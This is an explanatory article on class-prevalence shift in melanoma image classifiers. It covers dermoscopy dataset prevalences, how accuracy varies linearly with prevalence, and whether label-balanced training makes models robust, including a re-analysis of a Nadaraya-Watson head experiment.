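# Class-prevalence shift between training and deployment: how label-balanced training changes a classifier's accuracy

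## Prevalence, label shift and the skin-lesion task

A classifier is a program that learns from examples with known answers to sort cases into categories. Class-prevalence shift occurs when a condition is more or less common in the classifier's training data than in the place where the classifier is used. This often happens in medicine because research archives seldom hold sick and healthy cases in the proportions found in a clinic. Developers also create the shift on purpose. When one class is rare, they may train on equal numbers of each class so that the classifier cannot do well by ignoring the rare one, and then release it into a clinic where that class is still rare.

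*BCN20000* (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024) attributes 75% of skin-tumour deaths to melanoma, although other skin cancers are more common. Surgeons can cure melanoma by removing it early. Most pigmented spots are harmless, and many are moles (nevi), some of which look very similar to melanomas. A classifier that separates melanoma from other skin lesions therefore has a rare, dangerous positive class and a large negative class. The share of positives in a dataset or clinic is the prevalence, π.

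### From an image to a decision

The input is usually a dermoscopic image, a photograph taken through a dermatoscope, which is a handheld magnifier with its own light that shows structures invisible to the naked eye. A neural network turns the pixels into a score between 0 and 1, which users commonly read as the probability of melanoma. A lesion counts as a melanoma if its score is above the decision threshold, which is 0.5 by default. Lowering the threshold catches more melanomas but raises more false alarms, without changing the network.

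Suppose a network has judged 1,000 lesions at that default, and 100 of them are melanomas, so that π is 10%. A confusion matrix sorts the lesions by their true diagnosis and by the network's call:

| | Called melanoma | Called benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the network catches, here 80%. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Each comes from a single row, so neither depends on the ratio of melanomas to benign lesions. Accuracy, the share of all calls that are right, uses both rows and is (80 + 810)/1,000, or 89%. A program that called every lesion benign would have a higher accuracy, 90%, but miss every melanoma. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 85% for the network and 50% for that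 program. Positive predictive value (PPV) comes from a column instead. Of the 170 lesions that the network called melanoma, 80 are melanomas, so its PPV is 47%.

*Skin Lesion Classification Using Deep Neural Network* (Guissous, 2019) describes a network that classified eight kinds of lesion with 91% accuracy but had low sensitivity for melanoma, because it mistook many melanomas for nevi. Combining two networks, with a heavier penalty for missed melanomas, raised the sensitivity but lowered the positive predictive value (PPV). Guissous accepted this trade-off, reasoning that a false alarm does less harm than a missed cancer.

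AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives. The 100 melanomas and 900 benign lesions above form 90,000 pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the melanoma has the higher score (a tie counts as half). The confusion matrix does not determine AUROC because it records results at only one threshold. Since AUROC is calculated over these pairs, it does not depend on prevalence, and a classifier with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms. Qureshi and Roos (2021), in *Transfer Learning with Ensembles of Deep Neural Networks for Skin Cancer Detection*, combined several networks on a dataset in which fewer than 2% of the images showed melanoma. Their system reached an AUROC of 0.87, but its F1 score, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, was only 0.23 even at the threshold that maximised it.

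A network is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives 200 lesions a score of 0.3, about 60 of them should be melanomas. The network in the example is poorly calibrated and overstates the risk, since all 170 lesions that it called melanoma scored above 0.5 but only 47% of them were melanomas. A network can rank lesions well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every score would change the predicted probabilities but not the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

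### What label shift changes and what it leaves alone

Write x for the image and y for the diagnosis, with y = 1 for melanoma and y = 0 for anything else. The joint distribution of images and diagnoses splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x | y) P(y). The factor P(y) gives how common each diagnosis is, and P(x | y) gives how lesions with that diagnosis look. Label shift between a source s, where training happens, and a target t, where people use the model, means that

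Pₛ(y) ≠ Pₜ(y), while Pₛ(x | y) = Pₜ(x | y).

Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) give this definition in their survey, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) call the same thing prevalence shift in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. Melanomas are more or less common in the new clinic, but melanomas and benign lesions each look the same as they did in the old one.

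It follows that sensitivity and specificity carry over. Sensitivity is the probability that a melanoma scores above the threshold, which depends only on what melanomas look like, and under label shift that has not moved. The probability of melanoma given a particular image does not carry over. By Bayes' rule,

P(y = 1 | x) = π P(x | y = 1) / [π P(x | y = 1) + (1 − π) P(x | y = 0)].

If a lesion's appearance is five times as common among melanomas as among benign lesions, the chance that the lesion is a melanoma still depends on prevalence. The chance is 45% where one lesion in seven is a melanoma, 5% where one in a hundred is, and 83% where one in two is, even though the image and the biology are the same in each case.

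Under covariate shift, the mix of images P(x) changes while P(y | x), the chance of melanoma for a given image, stays the same. A clinic might see more large, dark lesions than the training archive contained, but each such lesion would carry the same risk as before. Castro and colleagues point out that a predictor trained in one setting is then equally valid in the other, at least if the model was flexible enough to fit P(y | x). Under label shift, even a perfect model of the training data gives wrong probabilities in the new setting.

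The appearance of a class can also change, which changes P(x | y). Castro and colleagues distinguish manifestation shift, in which the disease appears differently in the body, from acquisition shift, in which a different camera or protocol records the same anatomy differently. Doctors may also change the criteria that separate one diagnosis from another. Abdelsamea and colleagues call this concept shift and define it as a change in P(y | x). That definition alone is too broad, because label shift also changes P(y | x), as the five-to-one lesion shows. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes because the word "melanoma" has a new meaning, with no change in how many people have the disease.

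### Why the assumption suits a disease that causes the image

Whether P(x | y) is likely to stay fixed depends on the direction of causation between image and label. Castro and colleagues, who use skin lesions as a worked example, test for this by asking whether digitally editing the image before the label was assigned could have changed the label. Editing the photograph would not change a biopsy diagnosis, because the pathologist examines excised tissue. For biopsy-confirmed melanoma, then, the disease causes the image. The classifier predicts the cause from its effect, which Castro and colleagues call an anticausal task.

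The rest of the argument relies on the independence of cause and mechanism, the principle that how often a cause occurs carries no information about how it produces its effects. If melanoma becomes twice as common in a region, that by itself is no reason to expect melanomas to look different. The argument can fail, however, if whatever made the disease more common also changed the images. Sunlight, for example, causes skin cancer and also visibly damages the skin around a lesion.

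The argument is also weaker when a dermatologist assigned the label by looking at the lesion. Editing the image could change a verdict of "benign" or "suspicious", so the image causes the label. Public datasets mix these labels with ones confirmed by pathology. In HAM10000, a widely used collection from Austria and Australia, pathology confirmed 53.3% of the cases (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018, *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*). The other labels came from follow-up, confocal microscopy or the agreement of two experts. These methods were used only for benign lesions, so the doubt about causal direction applies to the negative class. Castro and colleagues leave open whether expert labels that nearly always match the biopsy can substitute for it.

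### How common melanoma is in the public datasets

Most of the large public collections belong to the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which has run classification contests since 2016. The prevalence of the positive class in these collections ranges from nearly one in four to one in a thousand.

| Dataset | Images | Positive cases | Prevalence | Origin of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
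| HAM10000 | 10,015 | 1,113 melanomas | 11.1% | Dermoscopy; Vienna referral centre and Queensland practice |
| BCN20000 (training part) | 12,413 | 2,857 melanomas | 23.0% | Dermoscopy; Barcelona referral hospital |
| ISIC 2019 (training part) | 25,331 | 4,522 melanomas | 17.9% | HAM10000 and BCN20000, with further images from New York |
| ISIC 2020 (training part) | 33,126 | 584 melanomas | 1.76% | Dermoscopy; many lesions per patient, six centres |
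| ISIC 2024 (SLICE-3D) | 401,059 | 393 malignant, of which 157 melanomas | 0.098% malignant, 0.039% melanoma | Crops from whole-body photographs, seven centres |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 2,298 | Three types of skin cancer | At most 58.4% malignant | Smartphone photographs; Espírito Santo, Brazil |

Much of this spread reflects which lesions people chose to photograph. HAM10000, which Tschandl and colleagues assembled from four archives, shows this within a single dataset. Melanoma appears in 680 of 3,363 images (20%) from the Vienna department's main digital archive, but in only 24 of 3,954 (0.6%) from its follow-up archive. The follow-up archive covers high-risk patients with many moles, whose nevi doctors photograph repeatedly to avoid unnecessary excisions. Without it, the melanoma share of HAM10000 would be 18%. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, mistakenly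 swaps the dataset's melanoma and nevus counts, which would put melanoma prevalence at 67%.

The figure for Barcelona is high because the hospital receives difficult cases from other centres in the region. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2019) note in *BCN20000* that most of the images show lesions that were hard to diagnose and had to be surgically removed. Adding this archive to HAM10000 is the main reason ISIC 2019 has a higher melanoma share than HAM10000 alone.

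Biopsy has a similar effect, which can be measured in ISIC 2020. For *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*, Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues (2021) collected images of melanomas along with other lesions from the same patients and from patients without melanoma, to give each melanoma its context. Of the 33,126 images, 31,118 show benign lesions that nobody biopsied. The other 2,008 show biopsied lesions, of which 584 were melanomas. Melanoma prevalence is therefore 1.76% across the whole dataset but 29% among the lesions that doctors found suspicious enough to biopsy. Even the lower figure does not estimate prevalence in the general public, since most of the contributing clinics specialise in high-risk patients.

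SLICE-3D removes most of the doctor's choice about which lesions to include. In *The SLICE-3D dataset*, Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) used photographs from a rig of 92 cameras that captures all the visible skin at once. Software cropped an image of every lesion wider than 2.5 mm and of any smaller one that a clinician had tagged. Including ordinary moles and freckles lowers the share of malignant lesions to about one in 1,020. Prevalence still varied between centres that used the same equipment and cropping procedure, from 0.02% in Basel to 0.16% in Brisbane.

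PAD-UFES-20 lies near the other extreme. Its images come from a free treatment programme in which most patients are descendants of European immigrants (Pacheco, Lima and colleagues, 2020, *PAD-UFES-20*). The patients are about 60 years old on average and have done farm work in the sun for many years. Doctors biopsied 58.4% of the lesions, including every cancer, so 58.4% is the upper limit in the table. Melanoma is scarce in the collection, so prevalence depends heavily on whether the positive class is "melanoma" or "malignant".

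Prevalence in the table is a share of images, and several archives hold more than one image per lesion. BCN20000 as a whole has 18,946 images of 5,583 lesions. If doctors photograph suspicious lesions more often than others, melanoma's share of images will exceed its share of lesions.

None of these gaps between datasets is pure label shift. Castro and colleagues observe that doctors refer patients for biopsy only if dermoscopy raises suspicion, so selection depends on the image. The benign lesions in a biopsy archive therefore look like cancer, whereas those in SLICE-3D are mostly unremarkable, so the negative class differs in appearance as well as size.

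### Ways to balance the training data

Natural-frequency training uses the classes in the proportions in which they arrived. With 1.76% melanomas, a network can lower its average error by leaning towards "benign", as Öztürk and Çukur (2022), in *Deep Clustering via Center-Oriented Margin Free-Triplet Loss for Skin Lesion Detection*, explain. Label-balanced training makes each class count equally, and developers have several ways to arrange it:

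- Undersampling discards cases of the common class at random until the classes are equal in number.
- Oversampling repeats cases of the rare class, often with small changes such as flips and crops.
- SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new rare cases by interpolating between a real one and one of its near neighbours.
- Class weights leave the data alone and multiply the penalty for errors on the rare class.
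- Balanced batches draw each small group of training images so that every class has the same expected share.

Qureshi and Roos warn that undersampling can discard informative cases and that oversampling lengthens training. Öztürk and Çukur add that a network trained repeatedly on the same few melanomas may memorise them. Cassidy and colleagues' analysis of the ISIC contests from 2016 to 2020, described in *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022), provides an example of undersampling at scale. Their combined collection had one melanoma for every 10.62 other lesions, and they also curated a balanced version with 7,848 training images, half of them melanomas.

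Class weights enter through the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. For n images with labels yᵢ and predicted probabilities pᵢ, the weighted cross-entropy loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ [w₁ yᵢ log pᵢ + w₀ (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

The two classes carry equal total weight when w₁/w₀ = (1 − π)/π. For melanoma against everything else, this ratio is 4.6 in ISIC 2019 and 56 in ISIC 2020. For malignant against benign lesions in SLICE-3D, it is about 1,020. Öztürk and Çukur object that such weights fit only one dataset, and that developers must reset them and retrain when the imbalance changes.

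Label-balanced training makes half the examples positive only when there are two classes. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues trained networks on BCN20000 with batches in which eight diagnoses had equal shares. Balancing therefore lowered melanoma's share from 23% in the archive to 12.5% in training.

Castro and colleagues list class re-balancing among the selection processes that depend only on the label. Dropping benign lesions at random changes their number but not their appearance, so it produces nearly pure label shift. If a developer trains a model on equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions from ISIC 2020, then applies it to new lesions in their original proportions, melanoma prevalence falls from 50% to 1.76% while the hospital, camera and kind of patient stay the same.

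## Why accuracy follows a straight line as prevalence changes

Under label shift, a fixed model with a fixed threshold keeps the same sensitivity and specificity in every clinic, so its accuracy depends only on prevalence. Of N lesions, πN are melanomas, and the model catches a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The other (1 − π)N are benign, and it clears a share of them equal to its specificity. Adding up the correct calls and dividing by N gives

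accuracy(π) = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · specificity.

Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, a paper for chemists who predict toxicity from molecular structure, rearrange this as

accuracy(π) = specificity + (sensitivity − specificity) · π.

Plotted against prevalence, accuracy is a straight line that runs from specificity, when no lesion is a melanoma, to sensitivity, when every lesion is. Its slope is sensitivity minus specificity, so the line is flat if the two are equal. For the network in the earlier confusion matrix, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, accuracy falls by one point for every ten-point rise in prevalence, from 89% at a prevalence of 10% to 82% at 80%. At 50% prevalence, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so balanced accuracy is the accuracy a model would have on equal numbers of each class.

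Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, draw the same line for the error rate, which is one minus accuracy. They distinguish the share of positives in the training data, in the test data and in deployment, and only the last belongs on the horizontal axis. A developer's reported accuracy is one point on the line, at whatever prevalence the test set had.

### Two thresholds on the same scores

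An artificial example shows how balancing alters the line. Suppose that a network gives each lesion a raw score, which it then converts into a probability. Benign lesions have scores that follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Melanoma scores follow N(2, 1). The two distributions overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. At a threshold t,

specificity = Φ(t) and sensitivity = Φ(2 − t),

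where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Accuracy is highest when the threshold sits at the score where a lesion is equally likely to be a melanoma or benign. A score of x is exp(2x − 2) times as common among melanomas as among benign lesions. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of melanoma, π/(1 − π), and setting the result to 1 gives the best threshold:

t(π) = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − π)/π].

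A model that has learned its training data perfectly assigns a probability of 0.5 at this score, with π equal to the training prevalence. The raw score that corresponds to the default threshold of 0.5 therefore depends on the training prevalence. After label-balanced training, it is 1, and sensitivity and specificity are both 84.1%. After natural-frequency training at a prevalence of 14.2%, it is 1.90, which lowers sensitivity to 54.0% and raises specificity to 97.1%. The figure of 14.2% comes from the melanoma experiment in *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head* (Wang, Nguyen and Sabuncu, 2023), where the accuracy curves of a balanced and an imbalanced model also crossed.

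The two models in the example differ only in their threshold, though real training may also change the scores. They rank every pair of lesions identically, so they have the same AUROC, Φ(2/√2) or 0.92. The table gives the accuracy of each model and of two benchmarks: a threshold reset to t(π) at each prevalence, and a program that calls every lesion benign.

| Prevalence | Balanced model (threshold 1.00) | Natural-frequency model (threshold 1.90) | Threshold reset at each prevalence | Every lesion called benign |
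|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 96.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 14.2% | 84.1% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 85.8% |
| 50% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 84.1% | 62.6% | 88.8% | 20.0% |

The balanced model's line is flat, while the natural-frequency model's accuracy falls 43 points across the range. But at 14.2% prevalence, the balanced model is less accurate than the program that labels everything benign.

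Drummond and Holte define a classifier's operating range as the conditions under which it beats both constant answers, "always negative" and "always positive". For accuracy, this range runs from 15.9% to 84.1% prevalence for the balanced model and from 5.1% to 67.9% for the natural-frequency one. At 1% prevalence, neither model is worth using if accuracy is all that matters. This is easy to overlook. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a published comparison of oversampling and undersampling. The comparison had used four ratios between the costs of the two kinds of error, and at two of them a constant answer would have done better than every classifier.

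### Where two lines cross

Call the balanced model A and the natural-frequency model B. They are equally accurate at the prevalence π* where A's extra correct calls on melanomas equal B's extra correct calls on benign lesions:

π* · (sensitivity of A − sensitivity of B) = (1 − π*) · (specificity of B − specificity of A).

Solving for π* gives

π* = (specificity of B − specificity of A) / [(specificity of B − specificity of A) + (sensitivity of A − sensitivity of B)].

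In the example, A's sensitivity is 30.1 points higher and B's specificity is 13.0 points higher, so π* is 13.0/(13.0 + 30.1), or about 30%. Among 1,000 lesions at that prevalence, A correctly identifies about 91 more melanomas than B, and B correctly identifies about 91 more benign lesions than A. B, the natural-frequency model, is more accurate below 30%, and A, the balanced model, is more accurate above it. If one model has both higher sensitivity and higher specificity, the lines do not cross and that model is more accurate at every prevalence.

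*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett, 2001) derives the same condition from the ROC plot, which shows sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity). Two classifiers make the same number of errors when the line joining their points has a slope of (1 − π)/π.

Crossings also occur between different kinds of model. Drummond and Holte compared a decision tree with a one-question rule on a Japanese dataset of credit applications. The tree made fewer errors when less than 44.5% of applications were positive, and the rule made fewer above that. The dataset itself is 44.5% positive, so a comparison at its original class mix would have suggested that the two models perform equally well.

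### The best threshold at each prevalence

Each threshold has its own accuracy line. At each prevalence, the highest of these lines gives the best achievable accuracy, which the table lists under "threshold reset". The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, or cup-shaped. In the example, the best accuracy falls from 100% when there are no melanomas to 84.1% at a prevalence of 50%, then returns to 100% when every lesion is a melanoma.

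Each fixed model's line touches this curve at the prevalence where its threshold is optimal, and lies below it everywhere else. That prevalence is 50% for the balanced model and 14.2% for the natural-frequency model. Where the two lines cross, both models are 84.1% accurate, but a threshold of 1.42 would give 86.1%, so neither way of training gives the best accuracy for a clinic with that prevalence. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) uses the same geometry, but flipped because it measures errors instead of correct calls. The lowest achievable cost is a concave function of prevalence, and a fixed classifier's cost is a tangent to it.

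Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues observed this loss in real networks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023). They tuned thresholds for 24 two-class medical imaging tasks on test sets with equal classes, then applied those thresholds to increasingly imbalanced test sets. The thresholds stopped being optimal as the imbalance grew.

The curve also shows that finding melanomas adds little to accuracy when they are rare. At 1% prevalence, the most accurate threshold is 3.30, which detects fewer than one melanoma in ten and gives 99.05% accuracy, compared with 99.00% for calling everything benign. A clinic that considers a missed melanoma worse than a false alarm would minimise expected loss rather than maximise accuracy, and would set a lower threshold.

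### Three meanings of "robust"

Researchers often describe label-balanced models as robust to changes in prevalence. This could mean that the models' accuracy stays constant, never falls very low, or stays close to what they would achieve with a reset threshold.

Constant accuracy makes a model predictable, but it does not make the model good. A coin toss has a perfectly flat line at 50%.

Because accuracy follows a straight line, it is lowest at one end of the prevalence range. A model's worst accuracy is therefore the smaller of its sensitivity and specificity, which is 84.1% for the balanced model and 54.0% for the natural-frequency model.

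A model's regret is its shortfall in accuracy against a reset threshold, which is the vertical gap between the line and the curve. The balanced model's regret is 14.9 points at 1% prevalence, 6.9 at 14.2%, zero at 50% and 4.7 at 80%. The natural-frequency model's regret at the same prevalences is 2.4, zero, 8.6 and 26.2 points. Because the curve is convex and the line is straight, the gap is largest at one end of the range. The curve reaches 100% at both ends of the full range, so a model's largest regret is 100% minus its worst accuracy. *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) proves the general result that if every prevalence is possible and all errors count equally, the classifier with the highest worst-case accuracy also has the smallest maximum regret.

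That equivalence breaks down when the possible prevalences cover a narrower range, as they would for almost any real clinic. If prevalence can be anywhere between 1% and 30%, each meaning of robustness leads to a different threshold in the two-Gaussian example:

| Aim | Threshold | Accuracy at 1% | Accuracy at 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant accuracy | 1.00 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 14.9 points |
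| Highest worst case | 1.42 | 92.1% | 86.1% | 7.0 points |
| Smallest maximum regret | 1.93 | 96.9% | 84.0% | 2.2 points |

The natural-frequency model's threshold of 1.90 is almost the same as the one that minimises regret. Its accuracy is also higher than the balanced model's throughout this range, because their lines do not cross until just past 30% prevalence. The balanced model is more robust only in the sense that its accuracy stays constant as prevalence changes.

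Provost and Fawcett set a stricter standard, under which a system is robust if it performs at least as well as the best available classifier for any class mix. A single fixed threshold rarely achieves this, so they propose storing every classifier that is best under some conditions and choosing among them when the system is used. With only the two models above, the system would use the natural-frequency model below 30% prevalence and the balanced model above it. Someone must still estimate the prevalence or use performance feedback to adjust the system.

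### When balanced training gives a flat line

When the class proportions, or priors, are unknown, one option is the minimax rule, the rule whose worst-case error rate is lowest. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) builds on the classic result that the minimax rule is optimal for the least favourable prior, which is the class mix at which the best rule's error rate is highest.

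On the accuracy chart, the least favourable prior is the prevalence at which the convex curve is lowest. If the curve is smooth there, its tangent is horizontal, so the rule that the tangent represents is equally accurate at every prevalence. This is the minimax rule: no other rule can have a higher minimum accuracy, because no rule's line can exceed the curve at that prevalence. It is also called an equalizer rule, as in *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016), because it equalises the risks of the two classes.

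Label-balanced training optimizes for accuracy at 50% prevalence. The resulting rule is the minimax rule only if the curve is lowest at 50%, which requires equal sensitivity and specificity there. They are equal in the example because the two score distributions have the same shape and spread.

Suppose instead that melanomas vary more in appearance than benign lesions, so that their scores have a standard deviation of 2. The best single threshold at 50% prevalence is now 1.24, which gives a specificity of 89.2% and a sensitivity of 64.8%. The balanced model's accuracy therefore falls by 24 percentage points as prevalence rises from zero to 100%. A flat line requires a threshold of 0.67, where sensitivity and specificity are both 74.8%, but this lowers accuracy at 50% prevalence by 2.3 percentage points. That threshold is optimal when two lesions in three are melanomas, so a developer would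 need to train on two melanomas for every benign lesion to obtain it.

Experiments also show that balancing the classes does not always reduce the largest regret over all class mixes. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues measured this regret for neural networks trained on eight public datasets, of which the closest to medical imaging was one on skin disease. Compared with training at the original frequencies, re-balancing lowered the largest regret on four datasets, raised it on three and left it unchanged on one. Most of these tasks assigned different costs to different errors, which complicates the comparison.

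The clearest example is a set of handwritten digits, where all errors counted equally and the ten classes were almost equal in size from the start. Re-balancing barely changed the largest regret, from 0.061 to 0.059. Some digits are harder to recognise than others, so equal numbers of examples had not produced equal error rates. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues' minimax regret method reduced the largest regret to 0.029. Their algorithm trains the network for a round, measures the errors in each class, gives more weight to the classes with the most errors and repeats.

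### Which metrics move with prevalence

Accuracy is one of several common metrics that change with the class mix. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show that PPV and the F1 score change too, unlike AUROC. With s for sensitivity and c for specificity, F1 is

F1 = 2πs / [π(1 + s) + (1 − π)(1 − c)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between true and predicted classes, from −1 to 1. Guesné and colleagues write it in the same terms:

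MCC = (s + c − 1) / √{[s + (1 − c)(1 − π)/π] · [c + (1 − s)π/(1 − π)]}.

Applied to the natural-frequency model from the original example, with its threshold fixed at 1.90, these formulas give:

| Metric | 1% prevalence | 14.2% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| F1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| MCC | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
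| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

As prevalence rises, accuracy falls, F1 rises, and MCC rises and then falls, even though the model does not change. F1 rises because it does not count correctly cleared benign lesions, and false alarms become fewer relative to the melanomas caught.

The ranking of two models can also change, as Brabec and colleagues show for F1 and for the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity. In the two-Gaussian example, the models' F1 scores cross at a prevalence of about 17%, while their accuracies cross at 30%. At 20%, the natural-frequency model has the higher accuracy (88% against 84%) but the lower F1 (0.65 against 0.68).

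A shift in prevalence can even hide a decline in a model's performance. Guesné and colleagues constructed a case in which a model's sensitivity and specificity were both lower on an external test set than on an internal one, yet its accuracy and MCC were higher because the two sets had different class mixes. Godau and colleagues measured such effects on 30 medical imaging tasks by comparing scores on a balanced test set with scores on sets where the largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest. Without correction to the networks, accuracy differed by as much as 0.18, MCC by 0.32 and F1 by 0.46, while balanced accuracy and AUROC remained reliable.

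Researchers disagree about how much this stability matters. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer MCC even though it depends on prevalence. Brabec and colleagues caution that AUROC can be determined mostly by thresholds that produce too many false alarms for anyone to use. In the example, AUROC also does not distinguish two models whose sensitivities differ by 30 points. A stable metric is useful for comparing results across datasets, but a clinic also needs to know how many errors to expect at its own prevalence.

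Developers sometimes try to answer that question by discarding test cases until the class mix matches the clinic's. Brabec and colleagues advise against this because smaller samples make the estimates less precise. It is better to measure sensitivity and specificity on all available cases and put the intended prevalence into the formulas.

The line is estimated more precisely at some prevalences than at others. If a test set contains 142 melanomas and 858 benign lesions, the natural-frequency model's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points at the test set's own prevalence of 14.2%. At 80% prevalence, the standard error is about 3.3 points because the estimate then depends mainly on the 142 melanomas.

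## The melanoma experiment: balanced and imbalanced models on changing test sets

Wang and colleagues reported this experiment in an appendix to a 2023 paper on how to train a network on images from several hospitals so that it still works at a new one. Their method included balancing the classes. To find out what balancing contributed, they trained one model with it and one without, then compared the models' accuracy while raising the share of melanomas in the test set.

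### How a Nadaraya-Watson head classifies an image

Most image classifiers have two parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a head turns the features into class probabilities. The head is usually a layer of learned weights, but a Nadaraya-Watson (NW) head compares the new image with labelled examples instead. E. A. Nadaraya and G. S. Watson published the underlying statistical method in 1964. Wang and Sabuncu adapted the method to neural networks in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification* (2022).

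The image to classify is the query, and the labelled examples form the support set. The model takes three steps:

1. The feature extractor computes features for the query and for every support image.
2. The model measures the straight-line distance dᵢ between the query's features and those of each support image i.
3. Each support image votes for its own diagnosis with a weight of exp(−dᵢ), so nearby images count most.

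With yᵢ = 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a benign lesion, the predicted probability is the melanomas' share of the total weight:

P(y = 1 | x) = Σ yᵢ exp(−dᵢ) / Σ exp(−dᵢ).

The head has nothing to learn. Training changes only the feature extractor, which learns to place lesions with the same diagnosis close together.

The result depends on how many images of each class can vote. Take a query at distance 1 from every melanoma in the support set and distance 2 from every benign lesion. With eight images of each class, its probability of melanoma is 73%. With three melanomas and 13 benign lesions, the probability is 39%, and the call at the default threshold changes from melanoma to benign. In general, for n₁ melanomas and n₀ benign lesions,

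odds of melanoma = (n₁/n₀) · (average weight of a melanoma / average weight of a benign lesion).

The ratio n₁/n₀ has the same role here as the prior odds π/(1 − π) in Bayes' rule.

### How the two models differed in training

Wang and colleagues trained on small batches of queries and drew a new support set for each batch. The balanced model's support set had eight images per class, 16 in all. For the imbalanced model, they drew one image from each class and the rest at random from the training data. They needed at least one image from each class because a support set without melanomas would give every melanoma query a zero probability of being melanoma, which makes the loss infinite.

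These two draws also make the imbalanced support set less imbalanced than the data. If it also has 16 images, it contains 1 + 14π melanomas on average. At a training prevalence of 3%, melanomas would make up 9% of the set.

The balancing seems to have applied only to the support images. The training objective sums the loss over every training image, and Wang and colleagues describe no balancing of queries. The example training loop in Wang's code repository, *Nadaraya-Watson (NW) Head* (username alanqrwang), chooses queries by shuffling the training images. It is a general example and not the melanoma script, but it also suggests that the classes kept their natural frequencies among the queries.

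If so, the balanced model's training was not fully label-balanced. The average loss over natural-frequency queries is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the natural frequencies, whatever the support set contains. A flexible network can get close to this even with a balanced vote, by placing doubtful lesions nearer to the benign examples. With enough data and training, the two models should make similar predictions, but they did not within the five passes through the data that Wang and colleagues used. Balancing the queries as well might have produced a larger difference.

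### The test and its result

Wang and colleagues used about 70,000 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive. Their feature extractor was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They trained the models on images from three hospitals, selected the best version of each using images from a fourth ("Barcelona1"), and tested them on images from a fifth ("Vienna1").

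The Vienna test set had 7,818 images, of which 6,705 were benign and 1,113 were melanomas, a prevalence of 14.2%. To raise the prevalence, Wang and colleagues removed benign images and kept every melanoma, which leaves 2,226 images at 50% prevalence and 1,391 at 80%. They measured accuracy at each prevalence because they considered F1 unsuitable for comparing test sets with different class mixes.

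The imbalanced model was more accurate than the balanced model at the original prevalence, but less accurate when melanoma prevalence was high. Wang and colleagues attribute this reversal to the imbalanced model's tendency to classify too many lesions as benign, and conclude that the balanced model is more robust to label shift.

### Robust to a rise in prevalence

If the removal was random, each curve is a straight line apart from sampling noise, and the crossing means the imbalanced model had higher specificity and lower sensitivity than the balanced model. Removing images also made the accuracy estimates somewhat less precise. For a model with 84% sensitivity and specificity, the standard error of accuracy at 50% prevalence is about 0.8 percentage points after the removal, compared with 0.6 for an estimate from all 7,818 images.

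The imbalanced model is more accurate at 14.2% prevalence, the lowest in the experiment, and the straight lines imply that its lead would grow steadily as prevalence fell further. It would therefore be the more accurate model in a clinic where one lesion in a hundred is a melanoma. The balanced model is more robust only when prevalence rises far enough.

Prevalence is more likely to fall than rise when a classifier moves from a research archive to screening. Even within the ISIC archive, most images come from sites with a lower melanoma prevalence than the test set. *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divided the archive into ten sites by place and time. One Vienna site has 7,818 images and a prevalence of 14.2%, so it is almost certainly the same test set. Six of the other nine sites have a lower prevalence, from 7.1% in Sydney down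 to almost zero in Massachusetts. Only one, in Barcelona, has a prevalence above 21%.

That Barcelona site has a melanoma prevalence of 40.4% and appears to be the "Barcelona1" that Wang and colleagues used to select models. If so, they chose the final version of each model using data with nearly three times the melanoma prevalence of the test set, which may have favoured versions with high sensitivity.

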